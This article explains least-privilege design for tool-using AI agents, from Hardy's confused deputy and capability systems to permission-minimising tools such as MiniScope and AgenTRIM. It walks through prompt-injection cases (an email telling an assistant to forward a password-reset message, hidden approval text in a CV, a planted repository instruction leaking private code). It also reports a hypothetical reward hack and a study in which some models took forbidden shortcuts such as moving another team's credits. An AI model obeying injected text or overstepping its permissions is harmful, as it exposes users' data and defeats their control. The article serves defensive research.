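# Least-privilege action spaces for AI agents and their effect on learned goals

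## What least privilege and learned goals mean for an AI agent

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task requires. Computer scientists set it out in the 1970s for machines that many people shared. It now also applies to AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that carry out tasks by operating other software. Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can cause. Because an agent's behaviour comes largely from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote, restrictions applied during training may also affect which goals it learns.

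### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a person "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". For example, a user might ask an assistant that manages their calendar and email to move Thursday's budget meeting to a time when everyone is free and to tell the other attendees. The language model receives this request along with a list of tools, each with a description and the arguments it accepts. It then writes a short structured text that names one tool, such as the calendar search, and gives a range of dates. The software around the model, called the host, runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses the week's events to choose its next call, and continues one call at a time to check the attendees' free hours, move the event and send a message.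 The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's decision to call a tool does not authorise the call. The system around the model still has to determine whether to carry it out.

An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into text, which changes nothing outside the conversation, and tool actions, which fetch information or alter something in the world. The action space also includes the arguments that each tool accepts. A mail tool that can write to any address offers far more actions than one that can write only to people already invited to a meeting, although each is one entry in the tool list. The space can also grow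 without any change to the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that an organisation approved for reading a calendar and that later gains access to email, files or payments.

### Permission, authority and the 1975 principle

A permission is a direct right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading the user's calendar. Authority is everything an agent can bring about, directly or through other programs and agents. Miller and Shapiro explain the difference in *Paradigm Regained* with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file, and that authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. In *Permity*, a mailing-list discussion of these terms, Alan Karp replied to Nicol (2026) with a more everyday case. Only the administrator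 and the web server have permission to read a site's home-page file, yet anybody who visits the site sees its contents, so someone who checked only permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets.

The calendar assistant can be in Bob's position. It may lack permission to open the payroll system, but if it can message a colleague's agent that has that permission, and that agent answers its questions, its authority includes payroll data.

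In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under the sixth, least privilege, programs and users "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

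Two other principles on their list are important in practice. Under "fail-safe defaults", a program starts with no access, and the designer states the conditions that permit it. A mistake in such a list usually causes a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that may go unnoticed. "Complete mediation" requires a check on every access to every object. For the assistant, these principles would mean that the host starts with an empty list of tools and checks each call, including its arguments, instead of trusting everything after a successful login.

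Miller and Shapiro point out that the 1975 wording leaves it unclear whether to minimise permission or authority, and they consider the difference enormous. People usually apply the term to permissions, which an engineer can list and withdraw one by one. Keeping that list short then limits authority, but the limit may be loose if other programs will act on the agent's requests.

Deciding what the "job" needs is also harder when the program is an agent. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions in advance, but an agent learns its task from the user's request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs access to that page and its comment box, and nothing else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a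 summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions.

Existing systems rarely divide access so finely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that an agent signed in to GitHub, a similar site, with one common type of access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access. An agent correcting a spelling mistake would have all of this access. Security engineers call such rights ambient authority because they apply to any request the program makes. They contrast them with capabilities, which are references that each carry the right to use one particular resource.

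### How training produces a policy

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. At each step, the agent observes part of the state of the world and takes an action, and the world then moves to a new state. For an assistant that manages calendars and email, the state includes the contents of the calendars and mailboxes and the plans of the people involved. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, with its many adjustable parameters.

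Zhang and colleagues write the aim of training as finding the parameters θ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the expectation averages over the attempts the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.90 with γ = 0.99. A high discount factor gives more weight to actions whose rewards come late, and obtaining an extra permission is often such an action.

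Some training schemes reward progress at every step, while others use an outcome reward, which depends only on the result. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, trains agents with a single reward at the end of an attempt, for completing the task. Suppose the assistant scores 1 if the budget meeting ends up at an hour when every attendee's calendar is free, and 0 otherwise. It can earn the point by finding such an hour or, if it has permission to edit other people's calendars, by deleting a colleague's dentist appointment. Deleting the appointment would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend.

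REINFORCE, one of the oldest training algorithms of this type, shows how such a habit would take hold. The agent makes many attempts. The algorithm raises the probability of the actions in attempts that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of those in attempts that scored below it. If a few early attempts included the deletion and scored 1, deletion would become more likely in later ones. The agent doesn't need to know about the score or seek it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the reward, and several goals may fit that behaviour equally well.

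### What an agent can be said to want

Several philosophical accounts of desire do not require feelings, so on these accounts a program could want things without having any. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) reviews these accounts, including Robert Stalnaker's, on which desiring an outcome means tending to do the things that would promote it if one's beliefs were correct. Daniel Dennett's test is whether treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. Other theories are stricter. On the hedonic theory, desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so, and a program with no experiences would therefore want nothing. Security and training depend on what an agent will do, whichever theory is right.

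A learned goal, in this behavioural sense, is the outcome that a trained agent pursues across situations, as inferred from what it does when its options change. If its options never change, an observer may be unable to infer the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level and a reward only for reaching it. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical scores throughout training, so the researchers could distinguish them only by moving the coin. They call the goal behind the reward the intended objective and the goal that the agent appears to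 pursue the behavioural objective.

The calendar assistant allows a similar test. It messages the attendees after each change, as it would whether its goal was for everyone to know the new time or just for a message to go out. If one address bounced, an assistant with the first goal would look for another way to reach that person.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goals cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems both in inferring them from behaviour and in searching for them inside a model. This is a serious problem for any claim to have found a system's one true goal, but less so for a modest claim, such as that an agent runs to the end of the level wherever the coin is, which anyone can check by moving the coin again.

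### Cannot, no reason, prefers not

Suppose the assistant has never opened the private calendar of the user's manager. It may lack the permission or the skill. It may be able to open the calendar but have no reason to, because doing so has not helped with any task so far. Or it may be able to open the calendar, and doing so would help, but it prefers not to. A log of its actions looks the same in all three cases. Its behavior differs between them when someone grants the permission or sets a task for which the calendar would be useful.

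Lack of skill is the easiest of these explanations to overlook. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that an agent may fail consistently because its abilities are limited, not because it lacks the goal. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) guards against this mistake by attributing a wrong goal to a model only if the model also had the abilities needed to achieve the intended one.

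Arghal and colleagues also tested how much an agent's attraction to a key depends on the key being useful. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate a small grid to reach a goal square. The agent picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way, and in 17% of runs when the door was removed but the key remained. In the grids without a door, three quarters of the agent's wasted moves went towards the key. Most of the key-collecting was therefore a response to the key's usefulness, but an object that resembles a means of access can attract an agent a little even when it opens nothing.

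Preference is harder to isolate, because the agent must have both the means and a reason. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came close in *Instrumental Choices*, which had ten models perform seven simulated office tasks at a command line. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits out of another team's budget, and the researchers varied the conditions one at a time. When they permitted the shortcut, models used it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and under 1% if it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. When they forbade it, models still used it in 4 of 210 runs with the official route open and in 37 of 210 with that route blocked.

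Even in the blocked condition, most runs did not use the shortcut. On the same budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 took no shortcut in any of its 168 runs across varied tasks and conditions, which is the kind of persistence that the definition of a learned goal requires. The inference is limited, however, because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recorded behaviour in short tasks with no live users and could not rule out that a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

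### Limits in training and limits in use

Narrowing an agent's action space raises two questions: whether it reduces harm from misuse and whether it changes what the agent learns to pursue. The harm can come from an outsider who tricks the agent, a careless user, or the agent itself choosing a harmful course of action. The two questions need separate answers, because a host that blocks an assistant from deleting other people's appointments protects those appointments whether or not the assistant would delete them if it could.

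The effect of limiting an agent's actions depends on whether the limit applies during use or during training. If the host removes a tool or rejects a call during use, the model's parameters stay the same, so its old tendencies are still there if somebody lifts the limit. A limit during training changes the attempts from which the policy forms. If no attempt can include deleting an appointment, the algorithm can neither reward nor penalise the deletion. Developers can also leave the broad tools in place and train the agent to avoid them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) takes this approach, with training meant to make an agent use low-privilege tools and turn to more powerful ones as a last resort.

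An agent's action limits can differ between training and deployment. A company may train its assistant with every tool but deploy it with only four, so the host must block actions the assistant learned to take with the others. Or it may train the assistant with only a calendar and connect a mailbox a year later. The assistant can then take actions that training never scored. Its good record with the calendar may reflect a preference for behaving well, the lack of a reason to misbehave, or only the lack of a mailbox to misuse.

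## How broad authority lets a program or an agent be misused

A program with more authority than its current job needs can do damage on an outsider's behalf, even if its code is correct and nobody has broken into it. The standard example is from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. A customer gave a compiler an unexpected file name, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The operating system allowed this because of how it stored permissions and how programs referred to files.

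### One table, stored two ways

In 1971 Butler Lampson described permissions as a table with a row for each subject (a user or program that acts) and a column for each resource. The table below applies this to the Tymshare machine described in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and shows the permissions while a customer is running the compiler.

| | Usage statistics (STAT) | Billing records (BILL) | Customer's own output file |
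|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | none | none | write |
| Compiler, run by that customer | write | write | write |

An access-control list (ACL) stores one column of this table. Each file has a list of the subjects that may use it. A capability system stores the rows, so each program holds references to the resources it may use. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that the two designs are not equivalent, although many computer scientists had concluded that they were because the entries are the same. They argue that the table shows permissions at only one moment, and that a comparison must also cover how entries change and how programs refer to resources.

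An access list is stored with a file and lists the users who may access it, so a program needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a text name. Anyone can type that name, even without a right to the file. A capability is a reference held by the program that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "no designation without authority".

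In practice, the designs also differ in what they treat as a subject. An access list has to name its subjects, which encourages administrators to keep them few and stable, usually one per user account. Every program a user starts then runs with all of that user's permissions. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate subject, so a user can start a program with only part of their own access.

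On Unix, a program opens a file by naming it, and the operating system checks the permissions of the account running the program. The program does not choose which of its permissions to use, and Miller and colleagues define ambient authority by this lack of choice.

### How a program obtains a capability

In an object-capability system, every program and resource is an object that can act on others only by sending messages through references it holds. An object can obtain a reference in four ways. It can hold the reference when the system starts (initial conditions), as when the host begins with a reference to the user's mailbox. It gets the first reference to any object it creates (parenthood). Its creator can give it some of the creator's own references (endowment), so a host could start an assistant with a reference to a single calendar. Finally, an object that holds references to two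 others can send one of them a reference to the other (introduction).

Frantz (2015) states the rule more briefly in a mailing-list thread named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*. A program must start with a capability, receive it, or create the object the capability refers to. In E, a programming language that follows this rule, a program that starts without the network capability cannot reach the network.

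In an introduction, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already holds references to both. If no chain of references connects a group of objects to the payroll system, no sequence of messages among them can create one. An engineer can therefore check the system by looking for such a chain instead of predicting what each program will do.

Under these rules, learning a resource's name does not grant access to it, so a stranger who puts a file name in an email does not give the recipient access to the file.

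### Hardy's compiler

The Tymshare compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare later added code to the compiler that recorded which language features customers used and wrote these statistics to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory.

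A customer learned the name of the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, and entered it as the debugging file. The customer had no right to write to it, but the compiler had the home files license, which it had been granted to write statistics. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system found this license and allowed the request. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

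The debugging code was correct when a programmer wrote it, because it could then use only the customer's permissions. It became wrong when staff granted the license for an unrelated purpose. Hardy considers several repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could reject BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and more would be added. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

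Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's. The compiler could now try to open the debugging file on the customer's authority, so a request that named BILL would fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission other than file access.

In the capability version, the compiler writes the statistics using its own capability to STAT, and writes the debugging output using a capability that the customer passes it for the debugging file. A customer without a capability to BILL cannot pass one, and typing the file's name has no effect.

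This repair narrows the compiler's authority from a whole directory to one file and keeps that authority separate from the customer's. Narrowing alone would have saved the billing records, but the customer could still have typed (SYSX)STAT and ruined the statistics. The compiler needed permission to write that file, so removing unnecessary permissions would not have protected it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not keep their authority separate.

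### The email assistant as a deputy

An email assistant that reads messages from strangers is in a similar position. Suppose the user asks it to summarise unread mail, and one message tells the assistant to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. This is prompt injection, where text that an application gives a model to read acts as an instruction.

With the stranger's message in its input, the model calls the search tool and then the sending tool. The host confirms that the session belongs to the user and runs both calls. The stranger chose the email and the recipient, but the calls ran with the user's permission. The summarising feature was safe from this attack while the assistant could only read mail and display text. It became unsafe when somebody connected the sending tool for other tasks, much as the debugging code became unsafe when Tymshare granted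 the license.

Capabilities would stop this attack too. To produce the summary, the host could give the assistant one capability to read the unread messages and another to display text to the user. The model might still write a request to forward the password-reset email, but it would have no reference to that email or to a sending tool.

The comparison is weaker when the task requires both capabilities. Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and debugging, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text). David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that the model only predicts the next token and enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

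The title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the input as data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text or training a model to give it less weight, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent them and calls the models "inherently confusable".

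An assistant can hold two well-chosen capabilities and still use one for the wrong purpose. Suppose a user asks it to answer a supplier's question about an invoice, and the host gives it access to the invoice folder and permission to reply to that supplier. A line in the supplier's message could lead the assistant to attach every other invoice in the folder to its reply. The supplier has no access to the folder, but the assistant legitimately has both capabilities that the leak requires. The host could limit the damage by granting access to one invoice, but only if it could identify the right one in advance.

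### Influence without naming a resource

Ordinary programs have this weakness too. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. The proof uses a small programming language in which each command runs with some party's authority and each memory location has an owner. The attacker fills in a part of the program that is left blank.

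Let $v_r(c)$ be the value in location $r$ after the whole program has run with attacker code $c$. Let $w_r(c)$ be the value after $c$ has run alone, with only the attacker's authority. In this notation, their basic definition counts a program as free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every $c$ and every location $r$ that the attacker wants to change,

$$\big[\forall c':\ v_r(c')=v_r(c)\big]\ \lor\ \big[\exists c'':\ w_r(c'')=v_r(c)\big]$$

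The first condition means the attacker's choice of code does not affect the location. The second means the attacker could have written the same value there without help. An attack occurs when both conditions fail, because the attacker has then used the deputy to change something the attacker could not have changed directly.

A simplified version of Hardy's compiler fails this test under access control but passes under capabilities, because the attacker cannot obtain a reference to a protected file. Two other short programs fail even with capabilities. In one, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can write to into a protected location. In the other, the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false setting the attacker controls. In both, the deputy already holds the reference it needs, and the attacker only influences what the deputy writes.

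David C's example of a recruiting system has the same structure. A company asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model is supposed to record a score, and the candidate hasn't named a file or borrowed a permission. Removing the model's permission to record scores would stop the attack, but it would also make the system useless.

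The candidate should also have some influence, since a better CV should earn a better score. Rajani and colleagues face a similar problem with the billing file, because a customer who submits a longer program may properly receive a larger bill. They let the programmer mark the billing command as an intended exception to the test. That is reasonable because the compiler calculates the bill from the program by a fixed formula, but a company that uses a model to judge CVs has no such formula for separating proper influence from manipulation.

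Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities stop every attack of this kind. Neither the privileged code nor the program's initial memory may contain references to protected locations that interest the attacker, apart from marked exceptions. They say these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. An email assistant under the same restrictions could not change anything that a stranger might want to change but could not change directly.

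Another defence, provenance tracking, labels each value with the least trusted source that has influenced it. The system then refuses to write a value with a low-trust label to a protected location. The full version also tracks influence through "if" statements and loops. It stops all confused-deputy attacks in the language used to test it, but the program has to do more work as it runs.

A developer usually can't tell which parts of a language model's input affected a particular output, so the cautious choice is to give everything the model writes the label of the least trusted text it has read. David C recommends a similar rule, which came from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes information from some party has its privileges reduced to that party's. An assistant that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the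 stranger could do. This would protect the password-reset email, but it would also stop the assistant from moving a meeting after reading an outside guest's reply. The user or some other trusted program would have to make the change.

### Cross-site request forgery

Web browsers have had a version of the confused-deputy problem for decades. When someone logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser attaches to later requests to that site. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser adds the cookie, and the site treats the request as the visitor's own. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues describe these attacks in *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection* as exploiting ambient authority and turning browsers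 into confused deputies.

*Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) reports that Gmail had a cross-site request forgery flaw in late 2007. An attacker supposedly used it to add a filter to David Airey's account that forwarded all his mail, and then took over his web domain. According to a footnote, Airey later repudiated the incident, so the case is poor evidence of actual losses, but the flaw did allow attacks of this kind.

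The most popular defence was a secret token that the site puts in its own pages and requires with each request. A malicious page can name an action in a request, but it doesn't have the token. The token resembles a capability because naming an action is no longer enough to have it carried out, though the token usually covers a whole session instead of one resource.

Sites that used tokens often left them off their login forms, so an attacker could log a visitor in to the attacker's own account without the visitor noticing. On PayPal, a victim who then registered a credit card would have added it to the attacker's account.

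Another defence is to check the Referer header, in which the browser reports the page that a request came from. Barth and colleagues measured how often this header was missing by placing advertisements on two networks. The advertisements caused 283,945 browsers to send requests to the researchers' servers. The header was often missing from unencrypted requests but rarely from encrypted ones. A site that used encryption and rejected every request without the header would have worked for 99.9% of the users they observed. To protect visitors' privacy, they also proposed a new header, Origin, which reports only the site, not the page's full address.

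These defences have not eliminated the flaw. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks cross-site request forgery third, up from fourth the year before. It also lists no flaws of this type in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with seven for the top entry, so the flaw's high rank does not show that attackers often succeed with it.

### Permissions that phone apps did not need

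Phone apps provide evidence on how often developers ask for more access than their programs use. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) examined 940 apps for Android 2.2. That version had 134 permissions, and developers had to declare the ones they wanted for an app before users installed it.

Android's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 methods, the operations that an app can call. The researchers therefore modified Android to log every permission check and ran automated tests that covered 85% of the methods available to apps. This revealed permission requirements for 1,259 methods. Their tool, Stowaway, then worked out the largest set of permissions that each app's code could need and compared it with the set the developer had requested.

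The researchers checked Stowaway by hand on 40 apps. It had flagged 18 of them for 42 unnecessary permissions, and the manual check confirmed 17 apps and 39 permissions. Among the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or 36%. Some of these apps chose which methods to call only while running, in ways that Stowaway could not fully trace. Without them, the rate was 32.7% of 795 apps, or about 30% after allowing for the false alarms found in the manual check. The true rate could be higher, because Stowaway treated a permission as necessary even if the app never ran the code that used it.

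Among the flagged apps in the group of 795, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues conclude that developers were trying to follow least privilege but often failed because the documentation was poor.

Many of the mistakes involved deputies, which are programs that act on another program's behalf. For example, an app can ask the phone's camera app to take a picture, and then only the camera app needs the camera permission. Of the apps that requested this permission unnecessarily, 81% used the camera app in this way. Their developers had confused the permissions their own app needed with those the camera app needed. Developers also had a reason to request more permissions than they needed, because Android did not automatically install an update that requested new ones.

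Stowaway measured excess privilege only against the permissions Android offered. An app that contacted only one server needed the internet permission, which also let it contact any other, and the study counted that app as correctly privileged. An app can therefore have few unnecessary permissions and still have much more authority than it needs.

### Can access lists do the same job?

*Capability Myths Demolished* rates access lists as dangerous for the confused deputy problem and least privilege as infeasible with access lists. Miller and colleagues also respond to the common objection that capabilities spread without control, explaining that an object can pass a reference only to an object it can already reach.

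Miller and colleagues show that capabilities can be revoked, contrary to the other objection. Alice can give Bob a reference to a forwarding object, which passes his messages to Carol, and later tell the forwarder to stop. Bob's reference then becomes useless, as do any copies he shared. Alice has to set up the forwarder before she shares access, whereas an administrator can delete Bob's name from an access list without having prepared for it.

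Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread* that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In the 2015 thread, Jerry Leichter called it a nice piece of work that "cheats a bit", because it considers clever designs for capabilities but only the basic form of access lists. As a counterexample, he recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's access list with others, so a list belonging to the running program could also take effect. He also thought the examples favoured capabilities and that access lists do better on other problems. In the same thread, Gutmann (2015) added that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost anything.

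Frantz replied that the paper added no extensions, since working object-capability systems had existed since the 1970s. That answers the charge about capabilities but not Leichter's point about access lists. Android partly supports Leichter's point, because it gives each app its own user identity, so a system that checks identities can separate one program from another. But it gives an app the same permissions for every task, and an agent's tasks may have little in common.

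In an earlier exchange about the web, in 2009, Adam Barth told a web-standards group that it was unlikely to settle a difference in security philosophy dating from the 1970s. Miller (2009) answered that advocates of access lists should concede if they had no defences left, and argued that Barth's Origin header only moved the confused-deputy problem elsewhere. Close, another participant, said the problem arises when a site copies an identifier from one site's response into its own request to another. That request carries the copying site's origin, although a different site chose the identifier. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple was not convinced that the science was settled, because the papers Miller cited mostly showed that capability systems could do certain things, not that they were the better design overall.

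The essay *ACLs don't* argues that access lists cannot decide correctly when more than two parties are involved, because the system loses necessary information as messages pass between them. The proofs by Rajani and colleagues support part of this claim. In the programming language they study, access control and capabilities both prevent a program from directly writing to a location its policy forbids, but only capabilities stop the attack on the compiler. However, their provenance tracking, which adds a record of who influenced each value to access control, stops attacks that capabilities miss. Access lists can therefore stop these attacks if the system keeps that record and has the resources to check it.

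Programmers can also combine capabilities with access lists. Hardy warned that some systems that did so got more of the disadvantages than the advantages, but Unix has long had a useful version. A user's shell can open an output file with the user's permissions and give the compiler the open file instead of its name. Miller and colleagues rate these open-file references, called file descriptors, as highly as full capability systems for avoiding confused deputies, even though Unix protects the files with access lists.

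## How an agent's tools and permissions are narrowed, and what that prevents

A host can narrow an agent's access by controlling which tools the model sees, whether a call may run at the current step, which arguments the call may carry, and how much data it returns. Restricting one of these often leaves open a misuse that only restricting another would stop.

### Cutting down one GitHub token

The broad GitHub token described in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write to any repository the user can access. If the user can access 20 repositories, the agent has 16 × 20 = 320 possible pairs of a writing tool and a repository. Correcting a spelling mistake in one file requires only one of these pairs. If the host hides the other 15 writing tools, 20 pairs remain, and if it also limits the agent to that file's repository,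 one remains.

| Where the host cuts | For one spelling correction | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Show one tool that reads files and one that edits them | Edit any file in any repository |
| Step | Enable editing only after the agent has read the file | Edit the wrong file at that step |
| Arguments | Accept only this repository and this file | Write harmful text into the file |
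| Returned data | Return this file and nothing else | Misuse whatever the file contains |

Going from 320 pairs to one does not make the agent 320 times safer, because a tool that comments on an issue counts the same as one that overwrites program code, and the remaining pair may cover a file that a company's website runs on. The count also leaves out the token's 24 or so read-only tools, which add about 480 pairs and can do serious damage. In one reported attack, which needed broad read access but perhaps only one place to write, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

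Weighting the tools helps a little. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives a visible tool a weight of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if its effect is irreversible, visible to outsiders or a transfer of value. This separates saving a draft from sending money, but a tool that reads private code still gets a weight of 0. The danger in the GitHub attack came from the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which no score that adds up tools one at a time can represent.

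A token with read-only access to just the public repository would have prevented that attack. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. A person or a program therefore has to work out which permissions each task needs.

### Finding the smallest permission that covers a plan

Online services already bundle their operations. When a user connects an app to Gmail, a standard called OAuth lets the app act on the account without learning the password. The app receives one or more "scopes", each of which permits a set of operations. Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes, so an agent usually cannot get permission for one operation alone.

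Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, arrange a service's scopes in a hierarchy. One scope sits below another if the broader one permits everything it does. The agent first submits its planned calls, and a solver then finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

$$\min \sum_{v}\mathrm{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v\in C_i}x_v\ge 1\ \text{ for every planned call } i$$

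Here $x_v$ is 1 if the user grants scope $v$ and 0 otherwise, $C_i$ is the set of scopes that permit call $i$, and the weight of a scope is the number of operations it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a larger total weight than necessary. Suppose two calls each have a narrow scope that permits four operations, while a third scope permits both calls and three other operations. The two narrow scopes have a total weight of 8, but the third scope alone has a weight of 5. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, an app can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

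If the plan needs a scope the agent lacks, MiniScope prompts the user to refuse it or to allow it once, for the current session, or always. A checker then compares every call with the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only to calls that pass, so the agent never holds the credentials.

In one MiniScope example, a user asks the agent to reply to the latest email about an event, but the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent needed only read-only access to read the email. Its new plan includes deletion, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The user refuses, and the task stops. This protection depends on the user noticing that a reply shouldn't require permission to delete email.

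Users may not notice when an agent requests a permission they should refuse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that people using its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly everything gets little practice in spotting a bad request. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" answered only a few prompts before the agent had every permission and the prompts stopped.

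The evaluation used requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications. MiniScope added 1–6% to running time, not counting the time users take to answer. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked language models to choose the scopes, the choices permitted between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many operations on average, depending on the model and the complexity of the task. They did not measure attack success. They also applied the solver to existing products and found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission for 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the connector offered only reading.

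MiniScope cannot make a permission narrower than the scopes a service defines. For example, an agent with a scope for sending mail can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover attacks that stay within a granted scope.

### Changing the tool list at each step

An agent rarely needs its most dangerous tool throughout a task. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the list of available tools as the agent works. Before deployment, it finds the agent's tools by reading and running the agent's code, then labels each tool as low or high risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes to the outside world are high risk, and tools that only read are low risk.

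At step $k$, the agent proposes a set of tools $S_k$. If $L$ is the set of all low-risk tools, the agent gets

$$T_k=\begin{cases}S_k & \text{if every proposed tool is high-risk}\\ L & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that proposes to search and read keeps all its low-risk tools, so it can still change its plan, but if it proposes only to send money, it gets only that tool. If it proposes to read a file and send money in the same step, it can read the file now but has to propose the payment again later.

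This rule alone would not stop an agent that follows an injected instruction, because proposing the payment is enough to make the payment tool available. A second model, the judge, has to approve each high-risk call. The judge receives a short summary of the task's progress, without the agent's reasoning. This keeps some of the attacker's text away from the judge, but the summary draws on what the tools returned, so an attacker who controls a tool's output may still influence the judge.

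Betser and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, workplace chat, banking and travel. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions of them with an injected attack. They report that attacks succeeded much less often and that the agent still completed most of its tasks, but that tasks took about 1.85 times as long. They cite slowdowns of three to nine times for two other defences, CaMeL and AgentArmor, but those figures come from each system's own paper, not from a test under the same conditions.

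In Iyer and Suresh Babu's design, called causal gating, the host decides which tools to show the agent without relying on what the agent proposes. Developers describe what each tool needs and what it produces. The host then shows a risky tool only if it lies on a shortest route to the user's goal and the required authorisation already exists. For example, a tool for sending email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. Injected text cannot make the model call a tool that the host has withheld.

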